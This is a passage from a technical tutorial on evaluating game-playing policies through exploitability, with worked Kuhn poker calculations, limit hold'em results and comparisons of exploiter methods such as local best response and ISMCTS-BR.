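R can also have the wrong sign when the game favours one seat. In Leduc poker, the first player loses about 0.086 chips per game at equilibrium. If the first player's average rose from −0.086 against training partners to −0.066 against strangers, it would be doing better, but R would be 0.23, wrongly indicating a 23% loss.

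A run often produces a single policy that plays both seats of a symmetric game. Write Aᵢⱼ for the average score of run i's policy against run j's. Since the game is symmetric and zero-sum, Aᵢⱼ = −Aⱼᵢ. Setting j = i gives Aᵢᵢ = −Aᵢᵢ, so every diagonal entry is 0. Each off-diagonal entry Aᵢⱼ cancels Aⱼᵢ, so the off-diagonal mean is also 0 and R is again undefined. If one seat has an advantage, averaging each pairing over both seats causes the same cancellation. The same problem arises in training. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had to define the learning objective separately for each seat because the return averaged over both seats is always zero.

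The problem is easy to miss because measured averages are rarely exactly zero. A diagonal mean of 0.01 and an off-diagonal mean of −0.02, both pure sampling noise, would give a "loss" of 300%. Using win rates also hides the problem, because both means are then 50%, so R is always 0 and the policies always appear to pass.

A steady score between training partners is no reassurance either. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, trained two learners against each other in a symmetric territory game. After 8,000 training games, one of them won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000 it won only 21.6%, while its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout. Singh describes the result as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow policies, but it can't have been an equilibrium of the game of winning and losing, since an equilibrium policy in a fair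 game does not lose on average to anyone. (The training rewards included bonuses that cost the other player nothing, so the learners weren't playing a strictly zero-sum game.)

### Reading a cross-run matrix in a zero-sum game

The matrix's individual entries are still useful if they record one player's score. If every run had reached equilibrium, every entry would equal the value of the game, v, which is 0 in a symmetric game. Here is an invented example with three runs of such a game, where a win scores +1 and a loss −1. Each entry is the row policy's average score.

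| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against other runs | Worst entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.25 | −0.3 |
| Run B | −0.8 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.35 | −0.8 |
| Run C | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.1 |

The diagonal and off-diagonal means are both 0, as they must be, but the policies are plainly not at equilibrium.

The worst entry in each row is the most informative because it gives a lower bound on that run's exploitability. Run B loses 0.8 per game to run A, so a best response would win at least that much from B. The bounds for A and C are 0.3 and 0.1. Run A has the best average, but run C has the best worst case, which matters more to a designer who cares about exploitability.

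If each run trains separate policies for the two seats, or if v is unknown, a similar bound applies to a pair of policies. With entries giving player 1's scores, the pair's NashConv is at least the highest entry in the column of its player-2 policy minus the lowest entry in the row of its player-1 policy. In the rock-paper-scissors table above, the bound for run 1 is 1 − (−1) = 2, which is the true NashConv.

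**Cycles** prevent runs from being ranked, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A player who chose among the three at random before each game, with probabilities 1/12 for A, 1/4 for B and 2/3 for C, would average 0 against each of them. Run A gets the smallest probability despite having the best average. Policy-Space Response Oracles, a family of training methods, builds on mixtures of this kind.

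*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui et al., 2025) found such a cycle among agents trained by three different methods to play competitive Pokémon with a single team. Over 100 games per pairing, the first agent beat the second 83–17, the second beat the third 83–17, and the third beat the first 62–38. The same kind of matrix can compare policies saved during a single run. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) used one to compare 30 opponents saved during badminton self-play, and patches in the matrix suggest that some matchups depend on style as well as strength.

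**The spread between seeds** shows how much the outcome depends on luck in training. In the example, the averages run from −0.35 to +0.25, so a designer who trained only one seed could have got a policy anywhere in that range. Outside opponents are useful extra columns because they give every run a common test. After Singh changed the training so that 20% of games were against a random opponent, ten seeds won between 55.7% and 93.9% of their games against one.

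Noise affects all three readings. When games end in a win or a loss and the players are about even, the standard error of an average score over n games is roughly 1/√n. With 100 games that is 0.1, as large as B's lead over C, so the cycle in the example might not be real. With 2,500 games it would be 0.02. The worst entry also tends to look worse than it is, because picking the lowest of several noisy numbers favours results that are low by chance. Replaying that pairing with fresh games corrects for this.

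Playing more games can't make up for having too few runs. Ten runs give 90 off-diagonal entries, but these are not independent because each run appears in many of them. Wolski and colleagues therefore used each seed in only one pairing when they estimated their margins of error. One of their training setups produced three noticeably weak seeds out of eight. If all eight had played each other, 18 of the 28 pairs would have included a weak seed, making the whole setup look poor.

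### Why a clean matrix does not bound exploitability

If every entry is 0 within the margin of error, this means only that none of the D runs beats any of the others. The runs are a tiny sample of all possible opponents, so the matrix can give a lower bound on exploitability but not an upper bound.

If every run of rock-paper-scissors ended at "always rock", the matrix would be all zeros and every policy would have exploitability 1. The same problem can occur in larger games, and adding seeds may not help, since the new runs would use the same training method that caused it.

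*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) argues that self-play is naturally better at removing weaknesses in zero-sum games than in cooperative ones. A cooperative learner avoids exposing its partner's weaknesses because doing so lowers the shared score, whereas a zero-sum opponent is rewarded for attacking them. This is a fair reason to expect fewer private conventions in zero-sum self-play, but it applies only to weaknesses that a training opponent finds and keeps attacking.

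The Pokémon results include a good example of a clean row that meant little. Among the agents trained on three teams, the top-rated one beat all ten others in the matrix, with 59–41 as its closest result. Angliss and colleagues then trained an exploiter against it, which won about 100% of its games. (Their measure uses the pairing of teams that suits the exploiter best.)

*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) compared head-to-head results with estimated exploitability for five training methods, using ten seeds of each. In a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, one method was nearly even with another, winning 49.7% of their games, but its estimated NashConv was 0.168 and the other's was 0.356. In a small version of Battleship, the method that beat all four others was the second most exploitable of the five, at 1.169, while the method that lost to all four was at 1.022. The estimates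 are lower bounds from exploiters with equal training budgets, so the true values could be higher and in a different order.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) reports a similar gap in a digital card game. A program that searches ahead won 50.5% of its games against the reigning champion, which does not search. But trained exploiters settled at a win rate of 90.1% against the champion and 61.9% against the searching program. The search settings differed between the two tests.

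## Computing exploitability exactly

A cross-run matrix tests a policy only against the opponents in the matrix. An exact calculation covers every possible opponent by computing the best response to the policy. This is easier than solving the game because the policy is fixed. The responder can treat the policy's moves as random events with known probabilities, like the deal of the cards, which leaves a one-player problem.

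### The best-response algorithm

*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the standard method, which visits every state of the game once. Suppose we are testing player 1's policy and player 2 is the responder.

1. Freeze player 1's policy.
2. Walk down the game tree from the start. For each hidden state that player 2 cannot rule out, such as each card that player 1 might hold, carry a weight: the probability of the deal times the probabilities that player 1's policy gives to player 1's moves so far. Leave player 2's own moves out of the weight, since player 2 is free to choose them.
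3. At each end of the game, multiply player 2's payoff in each possible hidden state by that state's weight, and add up the results.
4. Work back up the tree. Where player 1 or chance moves, add the values of the branches. The weights already contain the probabilities of those moves.
5. Where player 2 moves, compare the actions' totals over the whole information set and keep the highest.
6. The value that arrives at the start is the best response's average score. Repeat with the seats swapped, and add the two scores to get NashConv.

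The weights at an information set need not sum to 1, because rescaling them would multiply every action's total by the same factor. A player's later decisions have to be worked out before earlier ones, because what the player earns by passing depends on how they would answer a later bet.

### Kuhn poker with random players

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduces poker to three cards and one bet. Each player puts in 1 chip and receives one card from a pack containing a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1 then passes or bets 1 more chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 either folds and loses 1, or calls, and the higher card wins 2. If player 1 passes, player 2 can also pass, and the higher card wins 1, or player 2 can bet, and player 1 must fold or call. Each player has two possible decision points with each of three cards, so the game has 12 information sets.

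Suppose both players choose every action with probability 1/2. Their moves then reveal nothing about their cards, so the responder can treat the two unseen cards as equally likely throughout.

Player 1's last decision is whether to call or fold after passing and facing a bet. With the king, calling wins 2. With the queen, calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for an average of 0, which is better than losing 1 by folding. With the jack, calling loses 2, so folding is better. The "pass" column below uses these results, and its two terms are for player 2 passing and betting. In the "bet" column, the two terms are for player 2 folding and calling.

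| Player 1's card | Pass first | Bet first | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | ½(1) + ½(2) = 3/2 | ½(1) + ½(2) = 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Queen | ½(0) + ½(0) = 0 | ½(1) + ½(0) = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Jack | ½(−1) + ½(−1) = −1 | ½(1) + ½(−2) = −1/2 | −1/2 |

Each card comes up a third of the time, so the best response earns (3/2 + 1/2 − 1/2)/3 = 1/2 per game.

In the second seat, the responder faces a bet half the time and a pass half the time.

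| Player 2's card | Facing a bet | After a pass: pass | After a pass: bet | Average with best choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | Call, 2 | 1 | ½(1) + ½(2) = 3/2 | ½(2) + ½(3/2) = 7/4 |
| Queen | Call, 0 | 0 | ½(1) + ½(0) = 1/2 | ½(0) + ½(1/2) = 1/4 |
| Jack | Fold, −1 | −1 | ½(1) + ½(−2) = −1/2 | ½(−1) + ½(−1/2) = −3/4 |

The average over the three cards is (7/4 + 1/4 − 3/4)/3 = 5/12. NashConv is therefore 1/2 + 5/12 = 11/12, and the pair's exploitability is 11/24, or about 0.458 chips per game.

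Calculating each policy's own exploitability requires the value of the game, which Kuhn showed to be −1/18 for player 1. (He attributed the disadvantage to having to act first.) Against a best response, the random policy in the first seat loses 5/12, while an equilibrium policy would lose 1/18, so the random policy's exploitability is 5/12 − 1/18 = 13/36, or about 0.361. In the second seat, the random policy loses 1/2, while an equilibrium policy would win 1/18, so its exploitability is 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9, or about 0.556. The average of the two is 11/24, as expected.

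These figures differ from what each player would gain by switching to a best response. When both play at random, player 1 wins 1/8 per game on average, because player 1 has more chances to make the other player fold. Switching would therefore gain 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8 for player 1 and 5/12 + 1/8 = 13/24 for player 2. These gains also add up to 11/12, but neither equals either policy's exploitability.

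### Why the choice is made per information set

In step 5, the responder chooses one action for a whole information set. A program that chose the best action separately in each hidden state would let the responder see the opponent's card, and would overestimate exploitability.

Against random play in Kuhn poker, the mistake is small and matters only when player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet. A player who could see the other card would call against the jack and fold against the king, for an average of (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2 instead of 0. This happens in a sixth of games, so the responder's score rises by 1/12, and the pair's exploitability comes out as 1/2 instead of 11/24.

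The same mistake can make an equilibrium policy look exploitable. In one of Kuhn's equilibrium policies, player 1 always bets with the king and bets with the jack a third of the time. With the queen, player 1 passes, then calls a bet two thirds of the time. Suppose player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the king has weight 1/6 and the jack 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18.

- Calling earns 2 × 1/18 − 2 × 1/6 = −2/9.
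- Folding earns −1/18 − 1/6 = −2/9.

The two are equal, so player 2 gains nothing by choosing one over the other. But a faulty program would have player 2 call against the jack, for +1/9, and fold against the king, for −1/6, for a total of −1/18. That is 1/6 more than player 2 can actually get, so the program would report an exploitability of 1/6 for a policy whose true exploitability is 0.

Testing the code on a perfect-information game would not reveal the fault, because every information set there contains a single state. Kuhn poker is a better test because a correct program computes a value of exactly 1/18 for player 2 against this equilibrium policy.

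### Making larger games feasible

Limit hold'em is a form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. Johanson and colleagues count 9.17 × 10^17 states in the two-player game, so visiting each one would take about ten years at three billion states per second. They cut the time for computing exploitability to about a day, mainly by traversing a different tree.

The new tree contains only public states, which are the states an observer can tell apart without seeing any private cards. Kuhn poker has nine, one for each betting history, while the full tree repeats those nine for each of the six deals. The program walks the public tree once, passing down a list of weights, one for each card the opponent might hold, and returning a list of values, one for each card the responder might hold. The calculation is the same as before, but the program looks up each probability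 in the opponent's policy only once, instead of once for every hand the responder could have. In hold'em, a player can have up to 1,326 hands in a public state. Johanson and colleagues estimate that the change made their program 110 times faster.

They also sped up the showdowns, where the players compare hands. Comparing every possible hand with every opposing hand takes about n² steps for n hands. Instead, the program can sort the hands by strength and keep running totals of the weights of the weaker and stronger opposing hands as it moves up the list. After sorting, this takes about n steps. Two players cannot hold the same card, so for each hand the program subtracts the opposing hands that contain either of its cards. This subtracts the hand containing both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. The method made the evaluation 7.7 times faster with no loss of accuracy.

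Treating equivalent suits as one made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. The result is exact only if the policy under test also plays equivalent hands alike. Finally, the program split the tree into 24,570 independent parts, which each took about 4.5 minutes to process. The whole computation would take 76 days on one processor and just over a day on 72.

The sequence form also shrinks the calculation by avoiding the need to list every deterministic policy and put the results in a matrix. Kuhn poker has 27 such policies for player 1 and 64 for player 2, but *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) puts the number for Leduc poker above 10^86, although the game has only 288 information sets.

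The sequence form needs only one number for each sequence of a player's own moves: the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to those moves. If player 1 holds the queen and plays at random, the sequence "pass, then call" gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Write x for the list of player 1's numbers and y for player 2's. Player 1's average score is then

u₁ = xᵀAy

where A has an entry for each pair of sequences that ends the game, equal to the payoff times the probability of the deal. Suppose player 2 holds the jack and bets after the pass, a sequence with the number 1/2. The deal has probability 1/6 and player 1 wins 2, so this ending adds 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/6 × 2 = 1/24 to player 1's average.

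When y is fixed, Ay is a list of numbers, one for each of player 1's sequences. The program finds the best response by working backwards through player 1's information sets and keeping the best action at each, as before. The sequence form also makes past policies easy to average, because averaging their lists x entry by entry gives the right mixture.

### Limit hold'em, 2011 to 2015

Before 2011, nobody had measured the exploitability of any serious program in full limit hold'em. Johanson and colleagues began with some trivial policies. Always calling had an exploitability of 1,163 mbb/h, and always raising had 3,698 mbb/h. A member of an online poker forum had independently calculated the second figure in 2007. Johanson and colleagues then measured seven programs from the 2010 computer poker competition. The middle column shows each program's result against Rockhopper, the competition's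 top-ranked program, with a 95% margin of error.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135.4 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141.4 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237.3 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300.0 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318.5 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399.4 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 421.9 |

Rockhopper narrowly beat Hyperborean.IRO but was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO, which was not designed to approximate an equilibrium, won the part of the competition that rewarded total winnings, despite being one of the most exploitable of the seven programs. Even the least exploitable program could lose 135 mbb/h, more than two and a half times what a professional aims to win. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to be able to win that much without knowing the whole policy in advance.

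Four years later, Bowling and colleagues reduced exploitability to 0.986 mbb/h. They ran CFR+ for 1,579 passes over the full game, which took 68.5 days on 200 computers. They then checked the result with the 2011 best-response method.

They called the game "essentially solved" because a person could not reliably distinguish the policy from a perfect one in a lifetime of play. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. Winnings have a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds per hand, so the 95% threshold for detecting a loss is 1.64 × 5/√61,320,000, or about 0.00105 big blinds per hand (1.05 mbb/h), slightly more than the policy's exploitability.

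The two best responses also bound the value of the game. The policy in the dealer's seat wins at least 87.7 mbb/h against any opponent, so the value to the dealer is at least that. A best response in the dealer's seat wins 89.7 mbb/h against the other policy, so the value is at most that. The distance between the bounds always equals the pair's NashConv, which here is 2 × 0.986, or about 2 mbb/h. In Kuhn poker with random players, the same method gives only the wide bounds of −5/12 and 1/2 for player 1's value.

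Exact calculation is still infeasible for no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes. Timbers and colleagues put the game's size at about 10^160 decision points, so researchers have to estimate exploitability using opponents found by training or search.

### The exp-a-spiel benchmark games

Most researchers who train neural networks have measured exact exploitability only in small games such as Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues argue that these games are a poor test because a program can do well by learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations. They therefore wrote exp-a-spiel, a free software package that computes exact exploitability for five much larger games. It works with policies trained in OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games and learning methods.

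In 2D5F Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players then take turns making increasingly high claims about how many of the four dice show a given face, until one challenges the other. The other four games are classical and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and 3x3 Hex, all played without seeing the opponent's moves. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. A player who tries an occupied cell can try again under the classical rules but loses the turn in the abrupt versions.

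| Game | States | Information sets | Value to player 1 | Time for best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D5F Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 | 11 s |
| 3x3 Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 | 47 s |
| 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 47 s |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 27 s |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 27 s |

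The times are from a 24-core machine with 256 GB of memory. OpenSpiel's best-response code ran out of memory on that machine in all five games. In a smaller version of Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, OpenSpiel took 527 seconds and exp-a-spiel took 0.45 seconds. Rudolph and colleagues report that computing exploitability takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the machine and the game.

The package first converts both policies to the sequence form, which is about 1,000 times more compact than the game tree. For a neural network, this means looking up its probabilities at up to 27 million information sets. Next, the package computes Ay and the matching list for player 2, generating the entries of the matrix A as needed instead of storing them. In the four board games, it divides this work among processor threads by the first two moves (9 × 9 = 81 combinations). In Liar's Dice, where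 all bids are public and the dice are rolled at the start, it goes through the public states instead. Finally, it chooses the best action at each information set, working backwards from the end of the game.

At 90 seconds per policy, one machine could score 7,000 policies in about a week. Rudolph and colleagues did that many training runs to compare seven learning methods.

Because player 1 can always win Dark Hex, every policy for player 2 has exploitability 0, and a pair's score in this game depends only on its policy for player 1. Rudolph and colleagues also found a quick way to confirm that a deterministic policy for player 1 always wins. They played it against uniformly random moves and computed an average payoff of exactly 1. Random play gives every possible reply some probability, so the average would be below 1 if any reply could beat the policy. This check works only for a policy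 that always gets the best possible result.

### Mistakes that spoil comparisons

Readers can misinterpret even an exact exploitability figure, most commonly because papers define "exploitability" differently. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) uses it for the undivided sum, *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) for half the sum, and *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) for one policy's shortfall from the value of the game. Random play in Kuhn poker has a different exploitability under each definition.

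| What "exploitability" means | Random play in Kuhn poker |
|---|---|
| Sum of both best-response scores (NashConv) | 11/12 ≈ 0.917 |
| Half that sum | 11/24 ≈ 0.458 |
| First-seat policy alone | 13/36 ≈ 0.361 |
| Second-seat policy alone | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 |

The definition of exploitability can differ even within a paper. Rudolph and colleagues divide by two in their definition, but the formula in their appendix on exp-a-spiel omits the division. In games where a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the halved figure cannot exceed 1, so any higher value must be the undivided sum. If the software includes Kuhn poker, computing the random policy's exploitability in that game is a quick way to check which definition it uses. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which set out to reproduce published results, converted everything to the halved figure because the original papers used both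 definitions, sometimes in poker units.

Papers also define "ε-equilibrium" differently. *Easy as ABCs* defines ε as the most that either player could gain by switching strategies, which is 13/24 for random play in Kuhn poker. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* uses the sum of the two players' gains, which is 11/12 for the same play.

Measuring exploitability inside a simplified game is a more serious error, because no conversion can correct it. Poker programmers often group similar hands together to make the game small enough to solve. A policy can be almost unexploitable in that simplified game and still lose heavily in the real one, where the opponent can tell the grouped hands apart. Polaris, a program that played professionals in 2008, included an equilibrium policy for a simplified game with 266 million information sets. Johanson and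 colleagues found that this policy's exploitability in full limit hold'em was 235 mbb/h. Another Polaris policy was slightly less exploitable in the real game, at 227 mbb/h, even though it was computed as if the winner of each hand received 7% extra.

More training on a simplified game can also make a strategy more exploitable in the full game. Johanson and colleagues measured full-game exploitability as the solver ran on two simplified games. It fell quickly at first and then rose slowly, while exploitability in the simplified games kept falling. They compare this to overfitting. A designer who tracked exploitability only in the simplified game would keep training for too long.

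Researchers should score the same policy that will play. In the matching-pennies run, the last policy had an exploitability of 1.00 and the average policy 0.02, so scoring one and deploying the other would be misleading. Deploying the last policy is fine if that is the one measured. Bowling and colleagues did so in limit hold'em, skipping the average because they noticed that the current policies in CFR+ regularly came close to zero exploitability.

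A similar problem arises when a program uses its network only as a starting point and recomputes its moves by searching during play. The program's exploitability can then differ from the network's, since search may lower it or, if done badly, raise it. An exact score would require running the search at every information set, including those the program would rarely reach. At one second per search, that would take about 69 days for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the smallest of the five benchmark games by number of information sets, and 316 days for Abrupt Dark Hex. If the search uses random samples, it would have to run more than once at each information set, because the program's policy is then the average over all the results the search might give.

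## Estimating exploitability in games too large to search

To estimate exploitability in games like no-limit hold'em or Go, researchers freeze a program's policy and look for an opponent that beats it. A best response scores at least as well as any other opponent. Whatever an exploiter wins therefore gives a lower bound on the frozen policy's exploitability:

exploitability ≥ exploiter's average score − value of the game to the exploiter's seat

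If the exploiter plays both seats equally often, the game's values for the two seats cancel, so the exploiter's average score is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability averaged over the two seats.

An exploiter's score gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the exploiter wins nothing, the policy may be sound or the exploiter may be weak, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

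### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), an exploiter that needs little compute. LBR can query the opponent's frozen policy for the probability of any action with any hand, so it can use Bayes' rule to calculate exactly how likely the opponent is to hold each hand. It starts by treating all hands that don't include its own cards as equally likely. After each action by the opponent, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the policy would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

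LBR then compares its own options, assuming that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. Folding counts as 0. Let P be the pot, c the cost of calling, and w the chance of winning a showdown against the opponent's possible hands:

value of calling = wP − (1 − w)c

For a bet of a further chips, let f be the chance that the opponent folds at once, and w′ the chance of beating the hands that stay in:

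value of betting = fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)]

Suppose the pot is 10, calling is free and w is 0.4, so checking is worth 4. If a bet of 10 makes the opponent fold 60% of the time, and LBR beats the remaining hands 25% of the time, betting is worth 6 + 0.4 × (5 − 7.5) = 5, so LBR bets.

LBR has no access to the opponent's cards, so it plays legal poker and cannot win more on average than a best response. Lisý and Bowling ran it against four programs from the annual competition and one that treated every hand separately instead of grouping hands, but had considered only folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in. The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb/h, with 95% margins of error between 37 and 152.

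| Options open to LBR | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | No card grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all four rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| The four actions, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all four rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

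Each competition program could lose more than 3,000 mbb/h, but the estimate for Slumbot ranges from 522 to 4,020 depending on LBR's settings. LBR can also do worse with more options. It won less from Hyperborean 2014 with 56 bet sizes in every round than with no bets at all. This could never happen to a true best response, but LBR is greedy and bets large amounts early, before it has learned much about the opponent's hand. Forcing LBR to check or call in the first two rounds also builds a bigger pot, and Moravčík and colleagues note that the opponent then loses more from later mistakes.

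In the last column, LBR lost 536 mbb/h when it could use only the four actions, although a full best response limited to the same actions would have won 90 mbb/h. With 56 bet sizes, LBR won 2,403 mbb/h from the same program, so the four-action test alone would not have revealed the program's weakness.

Comparing LBR's results across settings also helps to show why a program loses. Against Hyperborean 2014, LBR won 4,789 mbb/h using only bet sizes that the program's strategy covered, and allowing other sizes did not increase its winnings. Most of that program's losses therefore came from grouping different hands together. By contrast, the program with no card grouping lost heavily only to bets that its strategy did not cover.

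LBR is slow because, for every bet it considers, it needs to know how the opponent would reply with each of up to 1,326 hands. Programs that solve the end of a deal for all hands at once are faster to test. Against these programs, LBR with n bet sizes takes about n + 1 times as long as ordinary play.

### Reinforcement-learning exploiters

LBR's assumption that everyone checks or calls to the end makes sense only in poker. A more general approach is to train an exploiter against the policy. As in the exact calculation, freezing the policy turns the game into a one-player problem, which we can try to solve with any standard reinforcement learning method. The exploiter learns by playing against the policy and doesn't need its action probabilities. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a poker benchmark, includes both a trained exploiter and LBR.

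Solly is a self-play program for Liar's Poker, a game in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) tested it by training a separate exploiter for each seat for a million steps, using deep Q-learning.

In the two-player game, the exploiter won 56% of 1,000 hands, an average gain of 0.12 units per hand with a standard error of 0.03. Dewey and colleagues also tried a network with hidden layers four times as large, which did no better. Network size therefore probably didn't limit the result, but the learning method could have.

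### ISMCTS-BR: adding search and a learned value function

Timbers and colleagues combined the two approaches in ISMCTS-BR, which stands for information-set Monte Carlo tree search best response. Like LBR, it works out what the opponent may be holding and looks ahead, but it learns the value of future positions instead of relying on a poker rule. At each of the exploiter's decisions it does the following:

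1. Use the frozen policy and Bayes' rule to compute the probability of every hidden state that fits what the exploiter has seen.
2. Draw one hidden state from that distribution and simulate play from it. The frozen policy supplies the opponent's moves.
3. For the exploiter's own moves, choose the action with the highest value of Q + c × p × √N/(1 + n). Q is the action's average result so far, p is the policy network's probability for it, n counts how often the search has tried it, N counts visits to the information set, and c sets how much to explore.
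4. On reaching a position not yet in the search tree, add it and use the value network's estimate. If the game has ended, use the actual result.
5. Update the averages and counts along the path, and repeat from step 2, typically hundreds of times.
6. Choose a move based on the visit counts.

After each game, the policy network trains to predict the visit counts and the value network trains to predict the result. The search keeps its statistics for whole information sets, so the exploiter cannot choose a different move for each hidden state. Step 1 matters because ordinary information-set search doesn't weight hidden states by the opponent's policy and may not converge to a best response, however long it runs.

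In games small enough to compute the best-response value exactly, the method found 98% of that value against uniformly random play in Leduc poker and 95% to 97% in small versions of Goofspiel. It found 95% to 99.9% against policies from ten passes of CFR+, which are harder to exploit. The next table compares the method with LBR in limit hold'em, giving winnings in mbb/h summed over both seats.

| Policy under test | ISMCTS-BR | LBR | Exact NashConv |
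|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Uniformly random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

LBR does slightly better against a player who always calls, because it assumes the hand will continue that way. Beating a random player takes more planning, and LBR misses about a third of the winnings available against one.

The general method doesn't always find more exploitability than LBR. It won 1,259 mbb/h against a reconstruction of Slumbot, while LBR with its best settings had won 4,020 mbb/h against the original. Timbers and colleagues take this as evidence that LBR depends heavily on hand-tuning for poker. For assessing Slumbot, the larger figure is still the more informative lower bound on exploitability.

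Timbers and colleagues also attacked two Go agents that they had trained with the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess, shogi and Go. The agents differed in how their value networks learned. The exploiter finished training with a win rate of about 20% against one and 40% against the other. A player who alternates seats must win more than half its games to show any exploitability, since a copy of the agent would score 50%, so their conclusion that the first agent was less exploitable is too strong.

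Training the exploiter in stages worked much better. It first faced an agent that ran one search simulation per move, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Its win rate rose to around 90%, which establishes that the agent has a large weakness. The earlier figures would have greatly underestimated the agent's exploitability.

The staged training addresses a problem that Timbers and colleagues met in an earlier version of the study. Their exploiter beat a chess agent saved after 50,000 training steps but not those saved after 100,000 or more. They suspected that it never won against the stronger agents and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, the earlier exploiter won by taking advantage of how the agent handled computer scoring rules, which count dead stones that human players would remove. A bound obtained this way applies to the game as programmed.

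In Leduc poker, ISMCTS-BR took 150 seconds to do what an exact calculation does in 30 millionths of a second, so it makes sense only where exact calculation is impossible. Step 1 also limits the method because the program must list every possible hidden state. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces that step with a neural network trained on earlier games to generate plausible hidden states. If the network generates implausible states, the exploiter plays worse, but whatever it wins in real games is still a valid lower bound on exploitability.

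A newer idea is to have a language model write the exploiter. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), the model produces best responses as readable programs instead of neural networks. A designer could then read the program to see what weakness it exploits, which is hard to do with a trained network.

### Continuous actions

In auctions or robotics, a player may choose any number in a range. The usual approach allows only a grid of values, but an exploiter on a coarse grid can miss weaknesses between the points, much as LBR with four actions missed weaknesses that it found with 56 bet sizes. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, note that a finer grid requires more samples and a larger model. Their self-play method instead learns a mixture of several bell curves, because an equilibrium may require randomising between distant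 values. An exploiter can be simpler, since it needs only one good action in each situation.

Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, learn best responses and use them to reduce exploitability during training. Let x be the players' current policies and y a set of alternative policies, one for each player. Define

φ(x, y) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)]

where x₋ᵢ means the other players' policies. This is the total that the players would gain if each switched alone, so its maximum over y is NashConv. The obvious approach is to adjust x to lower φ while adjusting y to raise it, but this can go round in circles. Suppose player 1 picks a number x, player 2 picks y, and player 1 wins xy. Player 2 wants y to be negative when x is positive, and positive when x is negative. Each time x changes sign, player 2 has to learn its reply all over again.

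One version of ApproxED avoids this by training a network b, with weights w, that takes the current policies as input and outputs a reply for each player:

change in x ∝ −∇ₓ φ(x, b(w, x)), change in w ∝ +∇_w φ(x, b(w, x))

The network can store different replies to different policies, so it doesn't have to relearn them. The other version keeps ten candidate replies per player and improves x against the best of them. At first, only the best candidate improved along with x, and in some games the other nine never became useful. So Martin and Sandholm update all ten, weighting them by rank so that the best gets ten times the weight of the worst.

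Over 64 trials per game, both versions converged faster than earlier gradient methods in the xy game, two-player Kuhn poker and rock-paper-scissors. In three-player matching pennies, they converged while the earlier methods diverged. These are small games, and the value of φ at the end of training is only a lower bound on NashConv. The replies were also trained alongside the policies they are meant to test. Training a separate exploiter from scratch against the frozen policies would be a better check.

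### A protocol

The experiments above suggest a procedure for producing an estimate that other people can interpret.

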